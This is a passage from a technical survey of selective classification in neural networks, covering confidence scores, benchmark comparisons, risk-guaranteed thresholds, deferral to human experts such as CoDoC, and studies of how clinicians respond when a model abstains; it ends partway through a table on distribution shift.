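SAM also reduced calibration error on ImageNet, from 3.4% to 1.5% for ResNet-50 and from 9.7% to 1.8% for the vision transformer ViT-S/16. The transformer's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 75.4%. Temperature scaling removed most of the difference in calibration for ResNet-50, leaving errors of 1.8% with ordinary training and 1.5% with SAM.

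This account does not explain why SAM improves the ranking of mistakes. Tan and colleagues compare SAM's effect on entropy to that of focal loss, which improves calibration but usually not the ranking. In Zhu and colleagues' results for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, SAM reduced the calibration error from 7.1% to 5.2% but raised failure AUROC, which measures the ranking, only from 88.5% to 88.6%. SWA raised AUROC to 89.7% and left the calibration error at 7.1%.

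## How the methods compare on equal terms, and what limits them

Most of the methods described so far beat the MSP in the papers that introduced them. In larger comparisons, where one group trains and tests every method, the MSP does much better against them.

### Six datasets and several kinds of shift

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from four research fields that had rarely tested their methods against each other, including failure prediction and OOD detection. Using six image datasets, they measured AURC on ordinary test images, images with corruptions such as blur or noise, images of unfamiliar varieties of a known class (such as a breed of ape missing from the training set), and images that belonged to no known class. Most results are averages over five training runs.

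The table gives AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for convolutional networks on ordinary test images. The last column is for a learned confidence output that DeVries and Taylor proposed in 2018.

| Dataset | MSP | MSP averaged over dropout runs | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 |
| BREEDS (ImageNet photographs) | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 11.0 | 9.71 |
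| CAMELYON (tissue samples) | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.22 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 | 5.68 | 7.27 |

The three specialised scores beat the plain MSP in 6 of 18 comparisons and beat the dropout average in 3 of 18. The dropout average needs 50 runs per image, so only the MSP comparisons are between methods that use similar amounts of compute.

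Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature consistently beats the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures. CAMELYON is an exception. ConfidNet halved the MSP's AURC there, and it also had the lowest AURC of the convolutional methods on tissue from a different hospital (0.132, against 0.143 for the MSP). But on iWildCam its AURC was more than twice the MSP's. Deep Gamblers had the best result in the table on CAMELYON, but its AURC on tissue from the other hospital was 0.218, much worse than the MSP's.

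Scores designed for OOD detection did best only on inputs far from the training data. One such score measures how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes. When a vision transformer trained on house numbers was tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, this score had an AURC of 0.0488, compared with 0.0527 for the MSP. On ordinary house numbers, it did worse than the MSP, at 0.0052 against 0.0040.

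### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

Pugnana, Perini and colleagues ran a wider comparison, mostly without distribution shift, in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*. They tested 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets, such as medical and financial records. By their count, earlier comparisons covered at most seven methods and ten datasets. For each dataset, every method used the same network design, and an automatic search chose the settings in 20 trials.

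Datasets differ in difficulty, so Pugnana and colleagues divided each method's selective risk by the error rate of always guessing the most common class on the same accepted inputs. These are the averages for the two best and two worst methods on problems with more than two classes:

| Method | 99% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, average MSP | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Single network, MSP | 0.197 | 0.127 |
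| SELE | 0.252 | 0.217 |
| REG | 0.256 | 0.256 |

SELE and REG each use half the training data to train a separate model that predicts the classifier's errors, which leaves only half for the classifier. At 99% coverage a system rejects only 1% of inputs, so SELE and REG must trail the other methods there mainly because their classifiers are weaker. They trail by more at 70% coverage because their scores also rank mistakes badly.

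On two-class problems at 70% coverage, the ensemble and the single network were nearly tied, at 0.365 and 0.363, and Deep Gamblers was the worst method, at 0.564. Deep Gamblers was already far behind at 99% coverage, at 0.615 against 0.488 for the single network with the MSP.

The ensemble with the average MSP always had the best average rank, but 8 to 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable from it, depending on the coverage and the type of problem. ConfidNet, SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and the same ensemble with entropy instead of the average MSP each did significantly worse than the leading methods at least once. The two versions of the ensemble contain identical networks, so only the score can explain the difference between them.

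### Asking whether a prediction survives small changes

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, October 2026) benchmarks a family of scores that the earlier studies left out. Kalita and Singh altered each image in six mild ways, such as a small rotation, slight blur or JPEG compression, and gave a high score if the predicted class stayed the same and its confidence barely changed. They ran 201 evaluations on convolutional networks, vision transformers and ensembles, with three training seeds per configuration.

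On unaltered test data, the consistency score detected mistakes worse than the MSP in every model family. For convolutional networks with frozen features, its failure AUROC was 0.057 lower (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), and it required 8 to 15 times the computation.

Kalita and Singh also explain why the score adds so little. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the two largest logits, and let $\Delta$ be the vector of changes that an alteration makes to the logits. The prediction can flip only if some rival class gains at least $\gamma$ on the predicted class. The relative gain of one logit over another is never more than $\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$, so a flip requires

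$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|.$$

Suppose the two largest logits are 4 and 3, and a rotation lowers the first by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.4. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.3, but the prediction stays the same. The original output already contains the gap $\gamma$, so the alterations can add information only if the change $\Delta$ tends to differ between mistakes and correct predictions with the same original output. Among images with similar gaps, the size of $\Delta$ predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. Consistency helped on some noisy or deliberately attacked images, where the original confidence is misleading.

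Unlike some specialised scores, CANARY and logit normalisation often improve on the MSP. Both stay close to the MSP or revert to it when there is no gain on held-out images.

### What the network and its training contribute

The choice of network can matter more than the choice of score. Galil and colleagues found that the MSP's failure AUROC ranged from 77% to 88% across 523 trained ImageNet classifiers from two public collections, with a median of 85%. By comparison, CANARY's average gains on altered ImageNet images were all below one percentage point.

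The best networks were a subset of vision transformers. One of them reached 99% selective accuracy at 47% coverage, and no other type of network reached that accuracy at a coverage above 30%. Other vision transformers, trained differently, ranked mistakes no better than ordinary networks, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the result. Some of the best networks had no pretraining on a larger dataset, and a large transformer pretrained on 4 billion images had an AUROC of 87.7%, below the best network's 88.5%, even though it was designed partly for good uncertainty estimates. So more training data doesn't explain the result either. Galil and colleagues compared the training settings and found no clear cause.

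The collections contain pairs of networks that differ in only one part of their training, which allows stronger conclusions about individual techniques. Knowledge distillation, which trains a student network to imitate the outputs of a teacher network, improved AUROC more than any other training technique examined. It helped even when the teacher was worse at ranking its own mistakes, so the student does not simply inherit a good ranking. Pretraining on a larger set of ImageNet photographs slightly lowered AUROC.

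A network's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its confidence ranks mistakes below correct predictions. Across all 523 networks, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.03. Within a single family of networks the correlation was often strong, but larger and more accurate networks ranked mistakes better in some families and worse in others. Jaeger and colleagues found that their transformer had a much lower AURC than their convolutional network on CIFAR-100 (0.0142 against 0.0702), but they attribute its advantage across datasets to higher accuracy and found the two types about equal at ranking.

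Some of the variation in AUROC among ImageNet networks comes from distortions that a simple correction can repair. EfficientNet-V2-XL had the lowest AUROC of all 523 networks, but normalising its logits brought it close to the best transformer. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling also improved most networks and brought the worst ones level with mid-ranked networks. AUROC tended to rise after scaling in networks that needed a temperature below 1 for calibration and to fall in those that needed one above 1. This supports the idea that studies of temperature scaling disagree because their networks needed corrections in different directions.

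The studies also seem to disagree about Monte Carlo dropout, which consistently lowered AUROC on ImageNet but improved AURC in the table above. At least part of the disagreement comes from the score used with dropout rather than from dropout itself. Galil and colleagues combined dropout with entropy and compared it with the plain MSP. In Jaeger and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, dropout with entropy was also worse than the plain MSP (0.0724 against 0.0702), but dropout with the average MSP was better (0.0670).

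### The oracle curve

Even a perfect confidence score cannot make a selective classifier arbitrarily accurate, because it does not change the predictions. If a classifier has accuracy $a$ on all inputs, the highest selective accuracy possible at coverage $c$ is

$$\text{acc}^*(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a, \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

The oracle curve shows the selective accuracy at each coverage when the confidence score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If a classifier is right on 80 of 100 images, this perfect ranking lets it answer up to 80 of them without a mistake. If it answers 90, at least 10 of the answers must be wrong, so its selective accuracy is at most 80/90, or 88.9%. At 95% coverage the limit is 84.2%. A hospital that wants 95% accuracy at 90% coverage therefore needs a classifier that is right on at least 85.5% of all images, whatever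 score it uses.

The selective classification gap, as Rabanser and Papernot call it, is the distance between this curve and the classifier's actual selective accuracy. If the 80% classifier reaches 85% accuracy at 90% coverage, its gap there is 3.9 percentage points. E-AURC is the average of this gap over all coverages.

### Five causes of the gap

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to label noise, limited model capacity, ranking error, finite samples, and a remainder that is mostly imperfect training and distribution shift. They define the first three using the true probability that each prediction is correct.

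Suppose half the images are clear and half are ambiguous, and the classifier is 95% likely to be right on each clear image and 65% likely on each ambiguous one. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so the oracle curve is at 100% when coverage is 50%. At that coverage, a score that ranked images by their true probability of being classified correctly would accept only the clear ones and reach 95%. If no classifier could do better on these images, the missing 5 points are due to label noise. If the actual score accepts a mixture of 80% clear and 20% ambiguous images, selective accuracy falls to $0.8 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 65 = 89\%$, and the further loss of 6 points is ranking error.

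Capacity is how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one on the accepted inputs. (Rabanser and Papernot's printed formula for this term does not fit this description, because it is not zero even for the best possible classifier.) In their theorem, the gap is at most the sum of noise, capacity and ranking error, plus an allowance for finite samples.

The sum has been called an error budget, but its terms overlap. On the accepted inputs, noise and capacity together equal the selective risk, and the gap cannot exceed the selective risk. In the example, noise on the accepted images is 11%, capacity is zero and ranking error is 6%, so the sum is 17 points, while the true gap is 11. The terms are useful for finding what is wrong with a system, but they do not divide the gap into shares.

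Limited capacity is the hardest cause of the gap to separate from the others. If labels had no noise, every prediction would be either right or wrong with certainty, and a perfect ranking would reach the oracle curve at any accuracy. A weak classifier makes more mistakes, but these also lower the oracle curve, so they widen the gap only if the score misranks them.

### Experiments on each cause

**Label noise.** Rabanser and Papernot spread out two crescent-shaped classes in a synthetic problem until they overlapped, and selective accuracy fell at every step. They found the same pattern with CIFAR images on which human labellers disagreed.

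They also tested a language model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, on multiple-choice exam questions, using the probability of its first answer token as the confidence score. E-AURC was 0.107 on all the questions, 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. A random ranking has an E-AURC of about $-\text{acc}\cdot\ln(\text{acc})$, which is at most 0.368, so the ranking on the noisiest quarter was at least 86% of the way from perfect to random. However, they sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on the answers. Agreement can also be low because a question is difficult rather than ambiguous, so some of this effect may not be irreducible noise.

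**Capacity.** Larger networks came closer to their oracle curves than a small convolutional network did on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of car models. The same appeared to be true of Gemma, whose E-AURC fell from 0.114 at 4 billion parameters to 0.091 at 12 billion on science questions, and from 0.107 to 0.082 on the exam questions.

But accuracy on the science questions also rose, from 56.2% to 68.9%, which lowers the E-AURC of a random confidence score from 0.324 to 0.257. The model's E-AURC was 35% of that value at both sizes. On the exam questions, the share rose from 35% to 37%. The larger model made fewer mistakes but was no better at ranking them below correct answers, so these results do not show that capacity reduces the gap except by raising accuracy.

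**Ranking error.** On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling left the gap almost unchanged, self-adaptive training reduced it slightly, and an ensemble of five networks reduced it most.

Rabanser and Papernot also measured how much information about errors was missing from the confidence score. They trained a small network on held-out images to predict errors from the classifier's internal features, much as ConfidNet does, and compared its squared error with that of the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-10, the small network's advantage barely grew during training. On CIFAR-100, it grew considerably when the classifier used the MSP, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly at all for self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On the car photographs, only the ensemble left little room for improvement. An error predictor can gain an advantage by correcting overconfidence without improving the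 ranking. Temperature scaling should have removed most of that part of the advantage, so what remains on CIFAR-100 probably reflects better ranking. The results show only changes since the first epoch, so the total amount of missing information is unclear.

**Finite samples.** None of these experiments isolates sampling error, but standard formulas give its size. At 95% confidence, the inequality behind the theorem puts the worst-case error in each estimated average at 4.9 points with 1,000 images and 1.5 points with 10,000. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of 1,000 accepted images, the standard error is about 0.7 points, which is still larger than many of the differences between published methods.

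Rabanser and Papernot tested selective prediction under distribution shift, using corrupted CIFAR-10 images and tissue samples from another hospital. Accuracy fell, which lowered the oracle curve, and the gap between that curve and selective accuracy widened. The scores therefore became worse at ranking mistakes.

In theory, running a classifier several times with dropout can separate two causes of uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual runs should reflect ambiguous labels, and disagreement between the runs should reflect unfamiliar inputs. Jaeger and colleagues found that average entropy was generally the better score on ordinary test images, as the theory predicts, but disagreement was not better under distribution shift. They conclude that these measures cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

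### Which methods can act on which cause

| Cause | What can reduce it |
|---|---|
| Label noise | Repeated or corrected labels, or an additional measurement of the same case |
| Limited capacity | A larger network, distillation, or training that raises accuracy, such as OpenMix and weight averaging |
| Ranking error | Logit normalisation, CANARY, checkpoint disagreement, ConfidNet, ViLU, ensembles, correctness ranking loss, OpenMix, SAM and weight averaging |
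| Finite samples | More held-out images |
| Distribution shift | Training or adapting the network for the new conditions, or detecting the shift |

Most methods in this field address ranking error, and those that leave the classifier fixed can address only that. Self-adaptive training can also limit the damage from wrong labels during training, but it cannot resolve the ambiguity of an unclear image. Calibration that preserves the order of the scores addresses none of the five causes.

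The table lists methods that can reorder predictions, whether or not they do it well. For example, Rabanser and Papernot recommend ConfidNet for ranking error, although it was among the weaker methods on several datasets in both large benchmarks. Ensembles have the most consistent support, but they take several times as much compute to train and run, and part of their benefit comes from higher accuracy.

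### What a fair comparison needs

The cleanest test of a confidence score compares it with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on the same trained classifier, as Shin and Kim did, so that any difference must come from the ranking. Methods that change the training need a second comparison in which the new network uses its own MSP. Feng and colleagues used this test in *Towards Better Selective Classification* and attributed the success of networks trained to abstain to better classifiers. Another option is to match accuracy, as Rabanser did for the checkpoint score.

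Equal tuning is harder to define. Pugnana and colleagues gave each search 20 trials, which cover each setting less thoroughly when a method has more of them. Liu and colleagues had tried 40 values of the payoff alone for Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-10. Pugnana and colleagues also selected settings partly by accuracy on all the validation images, not by selective risk. Deep Gamblers might therefore do better with more careful tuning, although needing it makes a method less useful in practice. The MSP should be tuned too, at least by computing it in 64-bit precision and trying a few temperatures.

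Repeated training runs matter because two networks trained with identical settings can rank their mistakes differently. Jaeger and colleagues used ten runs on CAMELYON because results varied so much, but only two on BREEDS. Pugnana and colleagues resampled each test set 100 times, which measures the effect of the choice of test images but not the variation between training runs.

Comparing methods that use different classifiers requires more than one metric. Accuracy, failure AUROC and either AURC or AUGRC together show whether a method makes fewer mistakes or is better at ranking them below correct predictions. If the intended coverage or error limit is known, the choice between systems should depend on selective risk at that coverage or coverage at that limit.

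## Setting the threshold and handing cases over

Even a good confidence score is of little use without a suitable threshold and someone to handle the deferred cases.

### Costs, coverage or risk

Users can set the threshold from the costs of errors and abstentions, from a target coverage, or from a limit on selective risk. Chow's rule uses the costs, but in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) doubt that many users can state them. Their example is assigning a cost to the decision to disengage a car's autopilot.

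A target coverage suits a team with limited time. The team sets the threshold at a percentile of the scores on unlabelled held-out inputs, but this does not control the error rate among the accepted inputs.

Limiting the selective risk requires labelled held-out data. The obvious method is to take the lowest threshold at which the held-out error rate stays within the limit. This tends to select a threshold at which the held-out sample happened to contain few mistakes. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested the method on simulated data with 200 labelled examples and a limit of 5%. On new data, the risk exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were overall.

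Some systems set the threshold as a compromise between several goals. In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the shortfall from a target accuracy, the distance from a target rejection rate, and the calibration error. They aimed to reject 5% of medical images and classify the rest with 99% accuracy. On one set of head scans, their ensemble of five networks rejected 6.7% and reached only 92.9% accuracy on the rest. A hospital that needs 99% accuracy would have to make that a fixed requirement instead of one term in the sum.

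### A threshold with a guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, a risk limit $r^*$ and a small probability of failure $\delta$. It then searches for the lowest threshold it can guarantee:

1. Sort the $m$ labelled held-out images by score, and take the score of the middle image as the threshold.
2. Count the accepted images, $n$, and the mistakes among them, $x$.
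3. Compute an upper bound $b$ on the true selective risk.
4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, try a lower threshold. Otherwise, try a higher one.
5. Halve the remaining range each time, for $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ steps in total.

The bound is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{x}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing at most $x$ mistakes in $n$ cases if the true error rate is $b$. If the true error rate were higher than $b$, this probability would be lower.

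With no mistakes, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = \delta$. For 300 accepted images and $\delta = 0.05$, the upper bound is 1.0%, so 300 images without a mistake are not enough to rule out an error rate just under 1% with 95% confidence. One mistake raises the bound to 1.6%.

The bound has another chance to fail at each threshold SGR tries, so SGR divides $\delta$ by the number of steps. With a held-out set of 500 images, it takes nine steps and uses $0.05/9 = 0.0056$ at each. The bound for 300 accepted images then rises from 1.0% to 1.7% if none are misclassified, and from 1.6% to 2.4% if one is.

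The proof assumes each threshold is fixed in advance, but the search chooses later thresholds from the results of earlier ones. Dividing $\delta$ by nine should still be about enough if the true risk falls steadily as the threshold rises, because only one path through the search can then lead to a first wrong acceptance. This argument fails if the score ranks some inputs badly. Zhou and Wang more cautiously divide $\delta$ by the total number of candidate thresholds. With 500 candidates, the bound for 300 accepted images with no mistakes would be 3.0%.

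### SGR on ImageNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR with the MSP and $\delta = 0.001$. They set the threshold on about 25,000 ImageNet images and measured the result on another 25,000. In the top-5 task, a prediction counts as correct if the true class is among the network's five most probable classes. With a risk limit of 2%, ResNet-50 answered 59.35% of the test images at a risk of 1.89%. In the ordinary task, where only the most probable class counts, coverage was 25.9% at the same limit.

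The test risk was within the limit in every experiment, but the published counts do not support a confidence of 99.9%. In the top-5 test, SGR accepted about 14,850 held-out images, and the classifier got about 269 of them wrong. For these counts and $\delta = 0.001$, the binomial equation gives a bound of about 2.2%, or 2.3% after correcting for 15 steps. Even without the correction, the reported bound of 2.00% corresponds to a confidence of only about 95%. The CIFAR-10 results have the same problem, since the reported bound for the 1% limit is 0.99%, but the counts give about 1.3% before correction. The algorithm itself is not at fault, but a real 99.9% guarantee would have required lower coverage than was reported.

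### What a guarantee costs

With few labelled examples, meeting a guarantee can eliminate most of the coverage. The table shows Zhou and Wang's results for simulated data in which 10% of all inputs were misclassified. They used 200 labelled examples, the exact binomial bound and $\delta = 0.1$.

| Risk limit | Coverage, no bound | Trials over the limit | Coverage, exact bound | Trials over the limit |
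|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.7% | 49% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 98.2% | 9% | 54.5% | 0% |
| 20% | 99.4% | 0% | 98.7% | 0% |

A $\delta$ of 0.1 allows the limit to fail in 10% of trials, but it failed in none of them. Correcting for all 200 thresholds was therefore probably stricter than necessary.

The choice of bound also affects how many labelled examples are needed. Hoeffding's inequality, a common and simpler alternative to the exact bound, adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the observed error rate, where $n$ is the number of accepted cases. This margin is the same however few mistakes the classifier makes. To guarantee a 5% limit in Zhou and Wang's setting, Hoeffding's inequality needs 1,520 accepted cases without a mistake, while the exact bound needs 149. Hoeffding's inequality therefore cannot guarantee a 5% limit for any classifier with 200 labelled examples.

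A guaranteed bound on error cannot make up for a confidence score that ranks errors poorly. Zhou and Wang applied the methods to detectors of faulty machine sounds, whose scores ranked errors only slightly better than chance. Every rule with a guarantee abstained on almost every input when the error limit was 20% or less.

### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction offers another kind of guarantee. It returns a list of classes instead of one, and the list is long enough to contain the true class at a chosen rate. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) combines this with abstention, using one threshold to accept inputs and another to set how probable a class must be to enter the list. If 99 held-out images pass the acceptance threshold and the limit is 5%, the list may miss the true class on at most four of them.

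The guarantee applies to both coverage and the risk on accepted inputs. It requires the held-out and new inputs to be exchangeable, which means that any ordering of them is equally likely. Abstention can break this condition because, if the acceptance threshold is set from the held-out inputs alone, the new input has no part in setting it and the accepted inputs are no longer exchangeable. One version of the method therefore includes the new input's score when it sets the threshold, so it has to repeat the calculation for every new input. A faster version sets the thresholds once, and its guarantee holds with high probability over the choice of held-out data.

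The slower version guarantees the risk only on average over possible held-out samples. With an average of 5%, half of those samples could produce a system with a 3% risk and the other half one with a 7% risk. SGR's guarantee is meant to hold for the system actually built, except with probability $\delta$. The slower version's risk also differs from SGR's, because a list of three tumour types counts as a success if it includes the right one. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a single high-probability guarantee for selective risk, coverage and the usefulness of the deployed system, after a search over a finite grid of thresholds.

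All these guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones, and they can fail when the data change.

### A threshold in use: sleep staging

For a fixed risk limit, a better score means fewer deferred cases. Song, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *COVER*, studied a network that assigns each 30-second segment of a sleeper's brain recording to one of five sleep stages. They wanted to accept as many segments as possible with an error rate of at most 5%, and to pass the rest to a more capable model. They tested on each of 20 people in turn, with a threshold set on data from four others.

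With the MSP, the system accepted 31.5% of the segments. A learned score, which also used the outputs of a second model and its disagreements with the first, raised this to 50.4%. The MSP's threshold turned out to be stricter, with a risk of 3.9% against 4.5% for the learned score, so the difference in coverage somewhat overstates the gain. A fairer comparison is to accept the same number of segments from each person, 20,639 in total. The accepted segments then included 1,467 mistakes with the MSP and 867 with a simpler version of the learned score.

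Song and colleagues chose thresholds by the observed error rate, without a guarantee, and one of the eight scores they tested had an error rate of 5.2%. They also left the second model to future work, so the study does not show how accurate the complete system would be.

### Errors after deferral

If a system has coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$, and a person is wrong on a fraction $h$ of the deferred cases, the overall error rate is

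$$\phi R + (1-\phi)h.$$

If the classifier has 80% coverage and a selective risk of 2%, and a person errs on 5% of the deferred cases, the total error rate is $1.6\% + 1.0\% = 2.6\%$. But the deferred cases are difficult for the classifier and may be difficult for people too. If the person errs on 15% of them, the total is $1.6\% + 3.0\% = 4.6\%$, and the person makes most of the errors.

If the same person would err on 2% of the accepted cases, their error rate working alone would also be 4.6%. The classifier would then save four fifths of the work without preventing any errors. Measuring $h$ on ordinary cases can make the classifier appear to prevent errors, because a person's average error rate can be far below their rate on deferred cases.

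### Learning to defer

A fixed threshold ignores who receives the deferred cases. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, take the expert's accuracy into account. If only the total number of mistakes matters, the best rule is to defer when

$$P(\text{expert is right} \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_k p^*_k(x),$$

where $p^*_k(x)$ is the true probability of class $k$. Suppose the classifier is 70% likely to be right on a blurred scan and the radiologist 60%. The system should answer, even though its confidence is low. On another scan, the classifier is 90% likely to be right and the radiologist 97%, so the system should defer. A single threshold of 0.8 would make the wrong choice both times. If deferral instead has a fixed cost, whatever the expert says, the rule becomes Chow's.

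The expert's probability of being right has to come from data. Each training image needs the true label $y$ and the expert's own answer $m$. Mozannar and Sontag add an extra output for deferral to the network, as Deep Gamblers does for abstention. With $q_k$ as the softmax output for class $k$ and $q_\perp$ as the output for deferral, the loss is

$$L = -\ln q_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\ln q_\perp.$$

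The indicator $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ is 1 when the expert is right and 0 otherwise. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on images the expert gets wrong, and it also rewards deferral on images the expert gets right.

If the expert is right with probability $e$, the loss is lowest when $q_k = p^*_k/(1+e)$ and $q_\perp = e/(1+e)$. For an image with class probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and an expert who is right 80% of the time, the outputs are 0.39, 0.11 and 0.06 for the classes and 0.44 for deferral. The deferral output is the largest, so the system defers, which agrees with the rule.

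A simpler approach is to train the classifier first, estimate the expert's accuracy separately and compare it with the classifier's. Mozannar and Sontag argue that this wastes a small model's capacity. In their example, the classifier can only draw a straight line between two classes, and the inputs form two groups that no single line can classify well. The expert is always right on the larger group. Training the classifier alone fits the line to both groups, so it works well for neither. Training it together with the deferral rule allows the larger group to go to the expert and the line to fit the smaller one.

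Their proof that the loss leads to the best rule assumes a model that can represent any function, so it does not cover this example. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points to a related weakness, which is that losses of this type lack realizable H-consistency. Minimising such a loss may fail to find a perfect combination of classifier and deferral rule, even when a limited family of models contains one.

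The method also needs an expert's answers for many training images, and the rule it learns applies to that expert. A hospital may need to collect new answers when its radiologists change.

### CoDoC: deferring to clinicians

Medical AI systems often come as finished products that a hospital cannot retrain. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built CoDoC, a deferral system that works with such products (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023). For each past case, CoDoC needs only the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.

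For each score, CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right, separately for patients with and without the disease. It then weighs how deferral would change sensitivity (the share of diseased patients detected) against how it would change specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared), and defers to the clinician at scores where doing so gives the better balance. Because the data include few diseased patients, many cut-offs can look equally good on past cases. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores to avoid choosing among these cut-offs by chance.

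The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. The table shows the settings that favoured specificity:

| Decision by | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9 | 93.9 |
| First reader alone | 62.7 | 92.8 |
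| Double reading | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4 | 96.5 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3 | 96.9 |

Deferral to double reading gave the best results and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than with double reading alone, although the specificities in the table correspond to a reduction of about 20%.

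The version that defers to one reader needed only 0.15 human readings per case. Dvijotham and colleagues describe it as more accurate than double reading, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, which means it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. In their statistical tests, they allowed a loss of up to five points before counting a result as inferior, a margin that a screening programme might not accept.

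On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues found that no deferral rule based on the AI's score could have helped significantly. Deferral can only improve accuracy if the score distinguishes cases that only the clinician gets right from cases that only the AI gets right.

The clinicians' opinions came from records, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical setting as hypothetical. None of the clinicians knew that an AI system had deferred a case to them, so the results depend on the assumption that they would have made the same decisions if they had known.

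### How people act when a system abstains

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested that assumption on the task of deciding whether photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras contained an animal. On a test set of about 150,000 images, their model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of the roughly 1% it deferred. They showed 80 deferred images to 198 people recruited online and varied what they told the participants about each image.

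People were right on 58.4% of the images with no message, and on 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder.

Showing the model's prediction made people less accurate on average. Correct predictions raised their accuracy by 5.1 points compared with no message, but incorrect ones lowered it by 8.7 points. Images that were difficult for the model tended to be difficult for people too. On images the model got right, most people already answered correctly without its prediction, so showing it had less room to help. On images the model got wrong, people were close to guessing and easily misled.

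Volunteers who labelled the full collection were right about 96% of the time, so their average accuracy would have badly overestimated performance on deferred images. Part of the drop comes from the study's design, because Bondi and colleagues chose the 80 images so that the model was wrong on half of them, and the online participants had little training. If a system defers 1% of its inputs, the message has little effect on overall accuracy, since a gain of 3.5 points on those inputs adds 0.035 points overall. At a deferral rate of 20%, the same gain would add 0.7 points.

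Telling people that a model has abstained can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients, based on real cases, with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The AI predicted each condition separately and could withhold some predictions while showing others. When it withheld a prediction, clinicians read that the model deferred to them.

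Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so that about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. These are the clinicians' results on the conditions concerned:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

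Withholding wrong predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. This increase was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy (55% versus 62%) was not. A simulation based on the clinicians' unaided decisions would have predicted no increase in missed treatments.

The clinicians may have read an abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. The predictions still shown may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. That could explain why the result differs from that of Bondi and colleagues, whose model gave or withheld a single answer per image. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by only 2 points among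 those who had. The experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

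## Changed data, attacks and uneven effects

A threshold that met its limit in validation can exceed it when the source of the inputs changes, or when someone manipulates the inputs or the network. Even without these changes, the same threshold can make answers more reliable for one group of people and less reliable for another.

### Two ways a threshold can fail

Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on 1,000 scans and wants a selective risk of at most 2.5%. It chooses a threshold that accepts 90% of the correct predictions and 20% of the mistakes. Two other hospitals then use the same classifier and threshold.

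| | Validation | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes among 1,000 predictions | 100 | 300 | 100 |
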